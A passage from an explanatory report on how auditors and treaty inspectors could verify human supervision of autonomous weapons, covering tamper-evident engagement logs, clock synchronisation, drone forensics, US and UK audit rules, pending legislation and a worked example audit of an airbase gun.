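Perfect scores in such tests deserve some caution, because the researchers choose the kinds of tampering and write the software that counts detections. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), which covers logging on small networked devices, reports that a double-counting error in its code had produced detection rates above 100%.

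### Signatures and changing keys

A digital signature shows which device sealed a record. The recorder signs each code with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An auditor can then distinguish the airbase console's log from one made on a laptop, unless someone has stolen the private key and used it to sign a forgery. But the state owns the console, so a valid signature is evidence only that the state's equipment sealed the record, and the record could still be false.

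Signatures may also need to remain secure for decades. Altmann expected inspectors to request records within about a year, but war crimes trials sometimes take place decades after the events. By then, quantum computers may be able to forge the types of signatures commonly used today. The design in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence* combines a hash chain with signature methods intended to resist attacks by quantum computers.

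*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger that reduces the damage from a stolen key. Nitro starts from a secret it shares with the auditor, then replaces its key after every entry and overwrites the old one. An intruder who takes over the computer at 03:00 finds only the current key, which is useless for forging the entries from 02:14. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the auditor will notice that they are gone.

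This works well against an enemy hacker or a soldier who wants to cover up a mistake. It is much weaker against a state, which controls the computer from the start and could copy the first secret before the logger overwrites it. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly accept that once an adversary controls the machine, nothing can guarantee that new entries are true.

### Copies outside the state's control

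If an outsider regularly receives the latest code, the state can no longer rewrite earlier entries. Computer scientists call this anchoring. It protects a record only once the code has been sent, so the interval between codes matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated that a recorder making one entry a second would leave a gap of 10 seconds if it anchored every 10 entries, and about 17 minutes if it anchored every 1,000. The 12-second airbase engagement could fall entirely within the longer gap. A recorder could avoid this by sending a code immediately after each shot.

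*CUSTOS* (2026), a design for preserving evidence of computer intrusions, has the same limit. It claims to detect only changes made after anchoring, and only while the signing key remains safe. Its test consisted of 1,000 attempts to alter a 10,000-entry log that the system anchored every 1,000 entries.

The outside copy can be a signed summary delivered to the other party, an entry in a public log, a certificate from a time-stamping service or an entry on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favoured a blockchain because disputing parties then don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They put the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 at about $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Parties to a treaty would already have agreed on a treaty body to keep the codes, so they would gain little from a blockchain.

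If the state's archive burns down, an outsider who holds only the codes can prove that a record existed but cannot recover its contents. A state could also send its codes late, so the treaty body would need to watch for irregular deliveries. This is easy when the console is at an airbase, but a control vehicle under radio silence may have a good reason to send its codes late.

### Hardware that attests to its own software

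Remote attestation lets an inspector check what software was running on a recorder that the inspected state controls. A protected chip computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The inspector compares this hash with that of a version both sides examined and agreed on beforehand. If the hashes match, the recorder was running that version.

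Bindschaedler and colleagues suggested using attestation to make it harder to leave actions out of the record. If the agreed software sends every action through the recorder, switching the recorder off would not be enough to act without leaving an entry. They left this for future work and noted that a compromised signing key or a route outside the protected part of the system would still defeat it.

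The main concern with a gun is that it could be fired by a route outside the protected part. Attestation can verify the console's software but not the circuit that fires the gun, unless the attested recorder also reads a sensor on that circuit. Attestation also does not correct flaws in the software. If the program both sides examined misclassifies light aircraft, the chip will still correctly confirm that the gun was running that program.

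Protected hardware can also slow the computer. Zhao and colleagues note that systems that save each event to tamper-proof storage before continuing need special equipment and add substantial delays under heavy load. A weapon with an 8.5-second window can probably spare a few milliseconds per log entry. Replacing the electronics in weapons already in service would be a far greater burden than the delay.

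### When two clocks disagree

A remotely operated weapon fires 150 milliseconds after its operator's command, according to the log. The console recorded the command and the weapon recorded the shot, and their clocks may differ by up to 200 milliseconds in either direction. The true gap is the recorded gap minus the amount by which the weapon's clock is ahead of the console's. It therefore lies between

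150 − 200 = −50 ms and 150 + 200 = 350 ms

A negative gap means that the weapon fired before the command. The log cannot prove that the command came first, even though every entry is authentic. If all clock differences within the limit were equally likely, there would be a one in eight chance that the weapon fired first.

The specification's wording matters because a tolerance can apply to each clock or to the difference between the two. If each clock may be wrong by 200 milliseconds, the two can differ by 400, so a recorded gap of 150 milliseconds means a true gap between −250 and 550. The same arithmetic applies to a supervising operator who tried to stop an attack. If the console recorded her hold command 150 milliseconds before the gun recorded the shot, she may have pressed the switch before the shot or up to 250 milliseconds after it.

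A cheap quartz clock may gain or lose 20 millionths of a second every second, or 72 milliseconds an hour. If one such clock gains time at that rate and another loses it, they will drift 200 milliseconds apart in about 83 minutes.

The equipment can measure the difference between the two clocks by exchanging test messages. Suppose the console sends a message at 0 milliseconds by its own clock and receives the reply at 90. The weapon's clock reads 100 when the message arrives and 110 when the reply leaves. The weapon held the message for 10 of the 90 milliseconds, so the two journeys took 80 in total. If both took equally long, the weapon's clock is 60 milliseconds ahead. If one took nearly all of the 80 milliseconds, the weapon's clock could be as little as 20 or as much as 100 milliseconds ahead. If the logs place the shot 150 milliseconds after the command, the true gap is therefore between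 50 and 130 milliseconds, which is enough to prove that the command came first.

A satellite link makes this method much less precise. With a round trip of 800 milliseconds, the worst-case error is 400 milliseconds, so the test would leave more uncertainty than the clocks' own specification does. Receivers for GPS or a similar system can keep both clocks accurate to a tiny fraction of a millisecond, but an enemy can jam or falsify the signals. A small atomic clock avoids that problem, and its price is reasonable for a missile battery but not for a cheap drone.

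The auditor can often establish whether the command came before the shot without comparing clocks. If the weapon records both the arrival of the command and the firing of the shot, both times come from one clock, and a constant error affects them equally. The weapon can also include a hash of the command in its entry for the shot. Nobody could have computed that hash before the command existed, so the command must be older than the entry. Neither method measures how much time the operator had.

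Bindschaedler and colleagues number their entries because a counter preserves the order even if the clock jumps. But the numbers show the order in which entries reached the recorder, which may differ from the order of events. The open-source drone autopilot PX4 logs data asynchronously, and *A UAV Testbed for Diagnosing Hardware Vulnerabilities* describes synchronising the separate streams of position, attitude and motor data afterwards. An auditor who reads the lines from top to bottom could easily mistake the order of two events that occurred a few milliseconds apart.

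### Engagements that left no record

A hash chain can reveal that an entry was removed, but not that an event never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their recorder's goals. Their design can reveal a missing batch of entries, but if a single action bypassed the recorder, the rest of the log would look normal.

Counting the ammunition is probably the best available safeguard for a gun. If the crew loaded 1,500 rounds, 1,240 remain and the logs account for 180, then 80 rounds are unexplained. A sealed counter on the firing circuit could keep the same tally continuously. Inspectors could count expendable drones in the same way. If a unit received 400, has 310 in store and has launch records for 82, eight are missing. Some discrepancies have causes other than unlogged attacks, such as misfires, training accidents and theft. The main drawback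 is intrusiveness, because inspectors need access to the stores and learn how many weapons the unit has left.

Records can also disappear without any dishonesty when a computer is overloaded. Zhao and colleagues compared four loggers on a server under deliberately heavy work, with 30 runs of each of seven tests:

| Logger | Protection against tampering | Share of records lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
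| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with protection added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

The two middle rows show that adding cryptography to a logger that was not built for it can cause records to be lost. Signing took time, so records queued up and the computer discarded those it could not store. The percentages don't apply to weapons, which produce far fewer entries per second than these servers. But a weapon could still lose records during a mass attack, when its computers are busiest and the supervisor has the least time. Armed forces should test recorders under that load. They should also number each event before it joins the queue, so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap.

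Even Nitro's 2% loss could matter if a lost entry was a hold command. A designer can reserve space for such entries with little overhead. Zhao and colleagues also built a version that discards repeated records to save space, which they acknowledge may make the timing less precise. Repeated records can be evidence in an engagement log, because ten presses of the same switch in two seconds suggest that the operator wanted the gun to stop.

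### Undeclared weapons

Inspectors cannot request the log of a weapon they do not know about. Altmann proposed that states exchange information on their uncrewed weapons, including photographs and sizes, and accept observers at military exercises and inspections of bases. He modelled the proposal on European treaties on conventional forces and on the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. The treaty body could also collect witness accounts and search the internet for signs of violations.

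These measures suit large drones that need runways and hangars. A small drone fits into a car, and a country that makes a million a year could leave thousands off the register without any visible change at its bases. Serial numbers on the main components would help, because wreckage with an unregistered number would at least be a reason to question the register. The cost per drone is small, but the factories would have to keep reliable records during a war.

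### Staged footage and mistaken sensors

In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, a camera films the operator's hands, and software can help detect whether such video has been manipulated. *DeepLayer-ID*, a detector designed for drones, scored 97.7% in normal conditions on a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The score fell to 94.8% with severe motion blur and to 94.6% for scenes altered by a type of image generator that was new to the detector.

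When forgeries are rare, a detector with scores like these can flag more genuine videos than forged ones. Suppose one video in 100 is a forgery, and a detector catches 95% of forgeries but wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. Only about 16% of the videos it flags would be forgeries.

Image analysis also cannot detect staging, because a camera that films an arranged scene produces a genuine video. It is better to compare the video with records from elsewhere. The picture on the operator's screen should match the weapon's camera footage frame by frame, allowing for the link delay. The treaty body could also send each console a fresh random number to display. A recording that shows the number must have been made after the number was generated, and a code sent to the treaty body afterwards shows that the recording was made before the code was sent. This requires regular contact with every console.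 It would show when the scene was filmed, but inspectors would still have to interview the operator and check the duty roster to find out whether the scene was genuine.

Sensor errors can make a record false even when nobody has tampered with it. The Patriot crews in Iraq would have sealed an authentic record of a missile that did not exist. Keeping raw data from different kinds of sensors helps guard against this, since a fault that causes a false reading on a radar rarely causes the same one on a camera. The logs in *A UAV Testbed* contain both the raw measurements that an enemy might falsify and the resulting commands to the motors. If a drone's navigation data shows straight flight while its gyroscope and motor data show a turn, an investigator knows that something is wrong.

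Compressed video at five megabits a second fills 2.25 gigabytes an hour, and unprocessed radar data can take many times more. A permanent base can store this easily, but a small drone may have to keep only the last few minutes, and every additional sensor adds weight.

### Data lost with the weapon or the link

When a drone explodes on its target, its log ends with its last successful transmission. Jamming is likely to be worst near the target, so the log often lacks the part that matters most.

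A weak link that can no longer carry video may still carry log entries. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a protected entry took up 512 bytes. Sending ten entries a second would take about 41 kilobits a second, less than 1% of the capacity needed for the video. A designer could prioritize entries on target selection, link status and commands. But a drone that transmits reveals its presence. The Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, and a weapon like that would have to break radio silence to send a log.

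Data can sometimes be recovered from a memory chip after the device around it is destroyed. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) describes the recovery of crash data from a car's airbag controller that was too badly damaged to communicate. Investigators photographed the memory chip with a scanning electron microscope, which showed the electric charge in its cells, and reconstructed the contents from the images. The method works only if the cells are intact, and a warhead exploding beside the chip is more likely to damage them than a car crash is. An armoured case like that of an airliner's flight recorder would make the chip more likely to survive, but those recorders weigh several kilograms, more than some loitering munitions.

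Wreckage also usually lands on the other side's territory. An attacking state that wants to clear its name may have to rely on a chip its enemy holds, while the enemy has physical evidence that does not depend on the attacker's log.

### Recovered drones

Kallenborn proposed building verification largely on evidence of this kind. He drew his essay from *Sherlock Drone*, a longer article he wrote with Plichta for the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute. The article presents drone forensics as an emerging method for law enforcement and for national and global security. Investigators would collect downed drones, examine their parts and software, and extract any flight logs, altitude data, images and video.

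Conflicting accounts of a drone's use in Libya had already shown the need for better evidence. Kallenborn recounts that a March 2021 United Nations report said a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

Extracting data from a drone can be unreliable. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho, 2026) describes attempts to copy the built-in software of three cheap Holy Stone models by clipping a reader onto the memory chip. Ordinary alligator clips worked in about half of the attempts and small hook clips in about three-quarters. For each of two models, every successful copy had the same hash, which is good evidence that the copies were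 correct. The copies from the third model all differed, and only one contained a recognisable block of compressed software.

These were undamaged toys with little protection. Kallenborn warns that military drones may be encrypted or destroy themselves, and that investigators lack the reference copies that exist for common commercial models. More and colleagues also had a much easier task than an arms inspector, because they wanted only a complete copy of the software. An inspector needs to know which of its functions was active during a particular attack, and a copy can show that the software was able to select a target without showing that it did.

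### Drones without a receiver

Kallenborn regards a drone's inability to receive remote commands as strong evidence that it operates autonomously. That inability can be hard to establish, as conflicting reports about the Russian V2U show. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication components an operator would need. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that Ukraine's Defence Intelligence found a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian carrier's SIM card in the V2U, and that the modem allowed a pilot to fly the drone by video.

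Both accounts may be right if Russia built more than one version. In that case, findings from one wreck do not apply to the whole type, and an auditor needs the drone that carried out the attack. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also cautions that judging from the hardware whether the V2U chooses its own targets probably involves a lot of nuance.

A missing antenna is weaker evidence than a missing receiver that a drone had no radio link to an operator. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Molniya with no visible control antenna. An antenna can sit inside the body or break off in a crash, so investigators should also look for the receiver.

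A drone with no receiver may have been flying to fixed coordinates, like the earliest Shaheds. To show that it was an autonomous weapon, investigators would also have to find software that selects targets. This distinction does not matter for a claim of supervision, because nobody could have called off either kind of drone.

A modem shows only that supervision was possible. For the V2U, the mobile network's records might show whether its SIM card was connected during the attack and how much data it exchanged. Unlike the engagement log, those records would be outside the attacker's control.

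Kallenborn also treats the presence of an AI chip as inconclusive evidence that a weapon is autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* supports this view, reporting that Ukrainian systems use AI to navigate the last stretch to a target but typically do not find, select and engage one by themselves. He regards the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a weapon is not autonomous. That goes too far for weapons with simple targets, since the Harpy and the Phalanx gun predate such chips.

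### Fast reactions and large swarms

Another of Kallenborn's signs is a weapon reacting faster than a person can. A bystander's video might show a drone turning towards a lorry 0.1 seconds after the lorry leaves a tunnel. People need about 0.2 seconds to respond even to an expected light, and a radio link would add to the delay. But the operator may have seen the lorry earlier through another drone's camera, or the turn may have been part of a programmed route. Target lock also reacts at machine speed, although a person has marked the target. Several such turns towards lorries that appear at unpredictable moments would be much harder to explain in these ways.

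A fast reaction by a supervised weapon is not in itself a violation. Outside evidence can still set an upper limit on the time a supervisor had to object, without relying on the attacker's log. If the same video shows the lorry appearing 1.2 seconds before impact, and there was no earlier sign of it, a supervisor had at most 1.2 seconds to object to that target. An ordinary camera records 25 frames a second, so the error in timing each event is about 0.04 seconds. A slow reaction proves little about human control, because an autonomous weapon may also react slowly.

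Suppose 60 drones pick separate targets within ten seconds, and investigators believe that eight operators were on duty. Each operator would have had seven or eight drones and about 1.3 seconds for each. The operators could hardly have approved each target or supervised each drone individually in that time. They could still have held the whole swarm with one command, so the auditor would need to know whether the drones accepted such a command.

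The estimate of eight operators may be too low, since others could be working from another city, or the drones may be following pre-programmed routes. Kallenborn considers it stronger evidence of autonomy when many drones adapt together to something unexpected. If a bridge collapses and 30 drones immediately divide its traffic among themselves, nobody can have programmed that response before launch. The CSIS account of the V2U describes groups that coordinate by visual markings, so radio silence does not rule out such coordination.

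Outside evidence is most valuable when it covers the same seconds as the log. If a state's log records a working link at 14:13:40 but the modem in the wreckage recorded its last contact at 14:09, at least one of the records is wrong. The state would have to know what had survived in the wreckage, what the phone network had stored and what bystanders had filmed to make a false log consistent with the outside evidence.

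## What auditors and inspectors can conclude

Two examiners can study the same reliable log and reach different conclusions, because they have different questions and different powers. If the automatic gun at the airbase shot down a light aircraft and killed the two people aboard, an auditor would ask whether the armed force had met its own rules on human control, and a prosecutor would ask whether a particular person had committed a crime. Accident investigators would look for changes that would prevent another such shot, and treaty inspectors would check whether the state had kept its promises to other states.

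| Examination | Who starts it | Standard | Access | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence audit | An audit office or inspector general, sometimes at a legislature's request | Enough reliable evidence to support each finding against a stated requirement | Most of the department's records, subject to secrecy rules | Recommendations and a public or classified report |
| Criminal inquiry | Police, prosecutors or a commander | Proof of every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt | Whatever investigators can obtain by order or warrant, though some of it may be too secret to use in court | Trial and punishment |
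| Military accident investigation | A commander or safety authority | The most likely causes | Usually wide, including confidential statements | Changes to equipment, training or procedures |
| Treaty inspection | A treaty body or another member state | Whether the evidence fits the state's obligations | Only what the treaty and the inspected state allow | A request for an explanation, or a finding of non-compliance |

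American military safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their confidential statements to discipline them. An operator may then admit that she was reading a message on another screen when the gun fired, but an auditor who later wants that statement may not get it. US law also bars courts from treating accident investigators' opinions about the cause of an aircraft accident as evidence.

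Commanders also order inquiries into particular strikes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the strike team mistook an aid worker for a bomber. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought people watching in real time could easily have missed the child. People controlled that drone remotely, but an auditor of a supervised autonomous weapon would face the same difficulty. The auditor could conclude from the video that there was a reason to stop about two minutes before the launch, but not that anyone had noticed it.

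No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is a possible model for inspections. Under that convention, a member state can request an inspection of another at short notice, but the inspected state may cover sensitive displays and log off its computers. Under similar rules, inspectors at the airbase might see the gun's console but not its log, unless the treaty expressly gave them a right to see it.

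### Audit rules in the United States and Britain

The main American standards for government auditors, the Government Accountability Office's Yellow Book, require "sufficient, appropriate" evidence for each finding, meaning enough evidence that is relevant, valid and reliable. They generally treat what auditors observe or calculate themselves as more reliable than what they learn indirectly, and evidence from an unbiased outsider as more reliable than evidence from the managers under audit. An armed force's own summary of its log is therefore weak evidence, even if nobody suspects dishonesty.

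An audit finding normally compares what happened with a criterion, then explains the cause and effect of any difference. How easily auditors can make that comparison depends heavily on how the criterion is worded. A rule that the hold-fire switch must work until one second before the gun fires would be easy to test, unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 does not define.

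The Yellow Book's rules on records cover the auditors' own file, which must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the evidence and the conclusions. The standards do not oblige an armed force to keep engagement logs, but auditors must report significant limits on their work, including refusals or long delays when they ask for records.

The Defense Department's inspector general can start audits without waiting for Congress and has broad access to the department's records. But the secretary of defense can stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, among other matters. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. If the secretary blocked an audit of the airbase gun, Congress would learn that the audit had been blocked, but not what the log contained.

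Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who reports to Parliament and is supported by the National Audit Office, can examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department uses its resources. The National Audit Act 1983 gives him this power and access to the documents he reasonably needs. He may not question the merits of the department's policy objectives, so he could investigate whether the Ministry of Defence achieves meaningful human control, but not whether it should aim for more.

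*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive known as JSP 936, states in a footnote that there "must always be context-appropriate human involvement" that achieves meaningful human control over an autonomous system's operation and effects. The directive also requires clearly defined means of exercising that control, but its main rules on scope, law and ethical principles do not set a minimum time for intervention.

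JSP 936 is weaker on records because it only recommends that teams produce and retain documentation in line with existing policy for software. It uses "should", which it defines as recommended good practice, rather than the compulsory "must". Software documentation, such as specifications, test plans and manuals, does not show what an operator saw at a particular second. Other rules may require teams to keep particular records.

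Under the directive, "risk owners", the people responsible for a system's risks, judge whether there is enough evidence to rely on it. That is sensible for daily management because they know the system best, but they also have an interest in its being ready for use. An outside auditor could check their judgement, but would first have to find out whether the weapon had an agreed exception, because the directive lets teams adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. The directive's cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

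Oversight inside the ministry has grown since then. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI. But according to *Supporting Resources*, a tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory, the public cannot currently see the second part of JSP 936, which contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

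The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 12 Assurance* (2023) tells defence organisations to plan safety management checks according to risk and to cover all their activities. An internal safety audit that followed this guidance might establish whether crews regularly test their hold-fire switches, but it would probably not reconstruct an individual engagement.

No public audit of interrupts in autonomous weapons is well known in either country. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a report on how to stop a particular weapon would probably be secret. GAO has published work on how the Pentagon develops and buys AI for weapons, but even a thorough audit of purchasing may not test a hold-fire switch.

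### American proposals for a duty to log

American law has come closer to requiring engagement records, though the annual defence act for 2026 did not go far towards this. The Institute for Law & AI lists a steering committee on advanced AI and a common framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses among the act's most notable AI provisions. The act also deals with waivers of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. An auditor can learn from information about waivers which weapons skipped a review, but not what an operator did during an attack.

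Senator Mark Kelly proposed a more direct duty in June 2026. His U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require autonomous weapons to keep sufficient records of target selection data, decision logic and "human operator actions" for a review after the engagement. The weapons would also need a way to intervene in or stop the use of force.

The duties to keep records and to provide a means of intervention both apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duty to provide a means of intervention also applies only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could field a drone with no receiver and argue that its design made a means of intervention inappropriate. The duty to keep records has no exception for design, so the drone would still need a log if one was practicable.

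"Human operator actions" would include a hold command. But when an operator does nothing, an auditor needs to know what was on her screen, whether the link was working and whether her switch was enabled. The bill does not list these details, although a court or auditor might decide that a review is impossible without them. It also sets no retention period, so a service could delete even an excellent log before anyone asked for it.

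The bill's incident repository might help auditors more than its logging clause. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of near misses, of failures in the interaction between people and weapons, and of cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if no attack followed. The reports would therefore include mistaken attacks that a supervisor stopped. The Patriot inquiries and the American car crash investigation had no such cases to count. With enough reports, auditors could begin to estimate how often supervisors catch errors, though crews would probably still fail to report some cases.

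Another clause would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" before the armed forces field them. A service might argue that its gun is supervised and so needs no certificate, although an auditor would most want someone to test the quality of that supervision.

According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee has since included substantial parts of Kelly's proposal in its defence bill for 2027. The committee's text would require means of intervention, an incident repository and records of the data and logic used to select targets. Liang's summary does not mention records of operators' actions. If the final law left them out, an auditor could learn why the gun chose the aircraft without learning whether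 anyone had tried to stop it. The bill would also give the testing office more work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Section 1653 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the bill's provisions on human oversight of the use of force. The bill also has a section headed "Records retention requirement", but that section is among provisions on the department's organisation and may be unrelated to weapons.

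According to Liang, the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the revision would have to cover mission planning. That would help an auditor who thinks people exercise most of their control before activation.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026) lists another proposal, an amendment for a pilot programme on technologies that authenticate "human authorization for consequential actions" and attribute it to a person. Such technology would suit Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which depends on linking a firing command to a named operator, but it would add little to the record of a supervisor who gave no command.

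None of the 2027 provisions was law by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the defence bill.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a narrower duty, which took effect on 8 September. Software teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. An auditor who knows which software version the gun was running could use these records to find out how that version was made and tested, but not what happened during the engagement.

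### Secrecy, contractors and deleted records

Auditors often lack information they need, commonly the rules of engagement. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) studied American policy from public documents and acknowledged that classified rules of engagement may contain more detail about operators' tasks. An outside auditor of the airbase gun has the same problem, because the log may show that the hold-fire switch worked while a secret order forbids the operator to use it without permission.

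An auditor with a security clearance can read the order but may be unable to quote it, so the public report might contain a conclusion without its main evidence. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, which is more reasonable if the auditor does not report to the command that operated the gun.

Contractors may also control the data. When an American company develops a component at its own expense, the government normally receives only limited rights in the technical data, and it may have no copy unless the contract required one. If the gun writes its log in a proprietary format, the auditors may need the manufacturer's software to read it, and the manufacturer has an interest in whether they find an operator's mistake or a faulty switch. An armed force can avoid depending on the manufacturer's software by requiring an open log format when it buys the gun.

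Congress is considering related changes. The U.S. Senate defence bill has a section headed "Modifications to technical data rights", and both chambers' versions contain "right to repair" provisions, which would make it easier for the services to fix their own equipment. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major reforms would survive in the final bill. The repair provisions concern maintenance, but manuals and diagnostic software would often help an auditor too.

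Even data that everyone agrees to share can be overwritten. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours and continued to run after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency before anyone switched it off. A weapon that stores video the same way could erase its footage of an engagement during an ordinary shift. The simplest remedy is for the console to automatically save the footage from the minutes around every shot.

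Bases also have to keep full logs for as long as an inquiry might need them. If a base deletes its logs after 90 days and a treaty body asks for one after seven months, the treaty body will have a hash but no file to compare with it. The base may only have been following its schedule, and an auditor should distinguish that from deletion after a request, which is a reason for suspicion. The missing file does not prove in either case that the operator was unable to intervene.

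Whoever owns the records also decides what outsiders see first. After Israeli drone strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024, Australia sent Mark Binskin, a former chief of its defence force, to examine Israel's response. Israel let him watch drone footage, but reportedly without the audio of the operators talking. Pictures and data can leave out someone's objection, as the undocumented warning aboard the Vincennes shows.

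### Source code and selective disclosure

States disagree about how much of a weapon outsiders should be able to examine. On the last day of the expert group's September 2026 session, Türkiye said that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", and its delegate asked for the statement to appear in the record of the meeting. The quotation comes from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record.

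The concern about disclosing a weapon's source code and training data is reasonable. The code could reveal how to deceive the weapon, and the data could reveal which objects its makers had photographed and how. A company would also lose a commercial advantage if a rival obtained either.

But an auditor seldom needs source code to judge whether an operator could have stopped an attack. The relevant evidence is the state of the switch and the link, what the display showed, and the times of these events. The auditor can test the gun itself and use a hash to confirm that it is running the same software as on the night of the attack. Source code matters for other questions, such as why the software classified a light aircraft as a drone or whether it contains a hidden mode. Türkiye's position would therefore obstruct some investigations of the weapon but still allow an audit of supervision. It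 would be a more serious obstacle if states counted engagement logs as proprietary technology.

The delayed and selective disclosure that Gubrud and Altmann proposed suits such an audit well. Months after the shot, the state could release 40 seconds of sealed records to inspectors and withhold the rest.

A 40-second excerpt from an engagement log would be more credible if the inspectors chose the period, because the state could otherwise leave out an earlier warning or a superior's order. The state should also have to keep the whole record until the inspectors finish, so that they can ask for another part if the first raises doubts.

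Some information stays sensitive for years. An enemy who knew the exact time margin could work out how many drones to send at once to leave supervisors no time to judge them. A national auditor with full access could instead calculate the margin and certify to the treaty body only that it was positive. This would keep the margin secret, but other states would have to trust the auditor, and rivals at war probably would not. As a compromise, the inspectors might accept raw records for a few engagements they choose and certificates for the rest.

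### From an audit file to graded findings

An invented file on the aircraft that the airbase gun shot down illustrates what an auditor can conclude. The gun marked the aircraft as hostile at 23:40:18.0 and fired at 23:40:30.0. The armed force states that the supervising operator could have stopped the gun. The auditors divide this claim into four findings and grade each separately.

**An interrupt was installed.** To establish this, the auditors need the gun's configuration on that night and an inspection of the gun itself. The log shows that the gun was in automatic mode with the hold-fire switch enabled. Six weeks later, the auditors press the switch and see the firing circuit open. Maintenance records show that nobody has changed the switch, the wiring or the software since that night, so they grade the finding as established. The manufacturer's manual alone would have shown only that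 guns of this type have a hold-fire switch.

**The switch was working during the engagement.** The console and the gun exchanged test messages every half-second, and the last reply arrived at 23:40:29.7. The firing circuit had passed a self-test at 23:30. The operator pressed the switch at 23:40:41.0, 11 seconds after the shot, and a sensor recorded the circuit opening one second later.

Nobody repaired anything between the self-test and the successful hold. The circuit could have failed after 23:30 and recovered by 23:40:41, but the log contains no sign of this. The auditors grade the finding as strongly supported. If they had only the self-test, they could write that the interrupt had passed a test ten and a half minutes before the gun fired, but they should not write that it "was operational" at the time of firing.

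**The time margin was positive.** At 23:40:20 the operator opened the track's details, and at 23:40:21.0 the panel displayed a transponder code that she had been trained to associate with civilian aircraft. The gun fired 9 seconds later. Judging by the successful hold, a command took about one second to take effect, so she had about 8 seconds to issue one.

The auditors also have to decide how long she needed. They show the same panel to 20 other crews in a simulator and do not stop the exercise when the gun would have fired. If they timed only the crews that beat the gun, they would leave out the slowest ones and make the task look easier than it was. Eighteen crews hold fire within five seconds of the code's appearance. With five seconds as the allowance, the margin is

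9 − 1 − 5 = 3 seconds

The armed force's case depends on the code being an adequate warning. A flashing alert about the code appeared only at 23:40:25.0. If the auditors count from then, the same allowance leaves a margin of 5 − 1 − 5 = −1 second, although people probably respond faster to a flashing alert than to a small code. The auditors grade the finding as supported, assuming the code was an adequate warning, and publish both results. They don't write that the operator "had 12 seconds", because her screen showed no reason to doubt the gun for the first three.

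**This operator could probably have used it.** To conclude this, the auditors need to know what else she was doing, how tired she was, what she had learned and what her orders allowed, in addition to finding a positive margin for trained crews in a simulator. They replay the whole engagement to another 20 crews, with her other tracks and the recorded radio traffic, and 17 hold fire in time. Given the small sample, the proportion of all such crews who would do so is plausibly between 62% and 97%.

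This is good evidence that the task was possible. But the operator was in the tenth hour of her shift, while the other crews had rested. The auditors also cannot see the standing orders on holding fire, which are classified above their clearance, and the base deleted the recording of the duty officer's voice channel after 30 days. Without these, they cannot tell whether the officer had to approve any hold, or had just told her to let the gun fire.

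They therefore grade this finding as not determined. They can still write that if she was free to hold fire without permission, she could probably have prevented the shot. The hold at 23:40:41 does not show whether she was free to act earlier, because someone may have ordered it.

The words for an operator's inaction need particular care:
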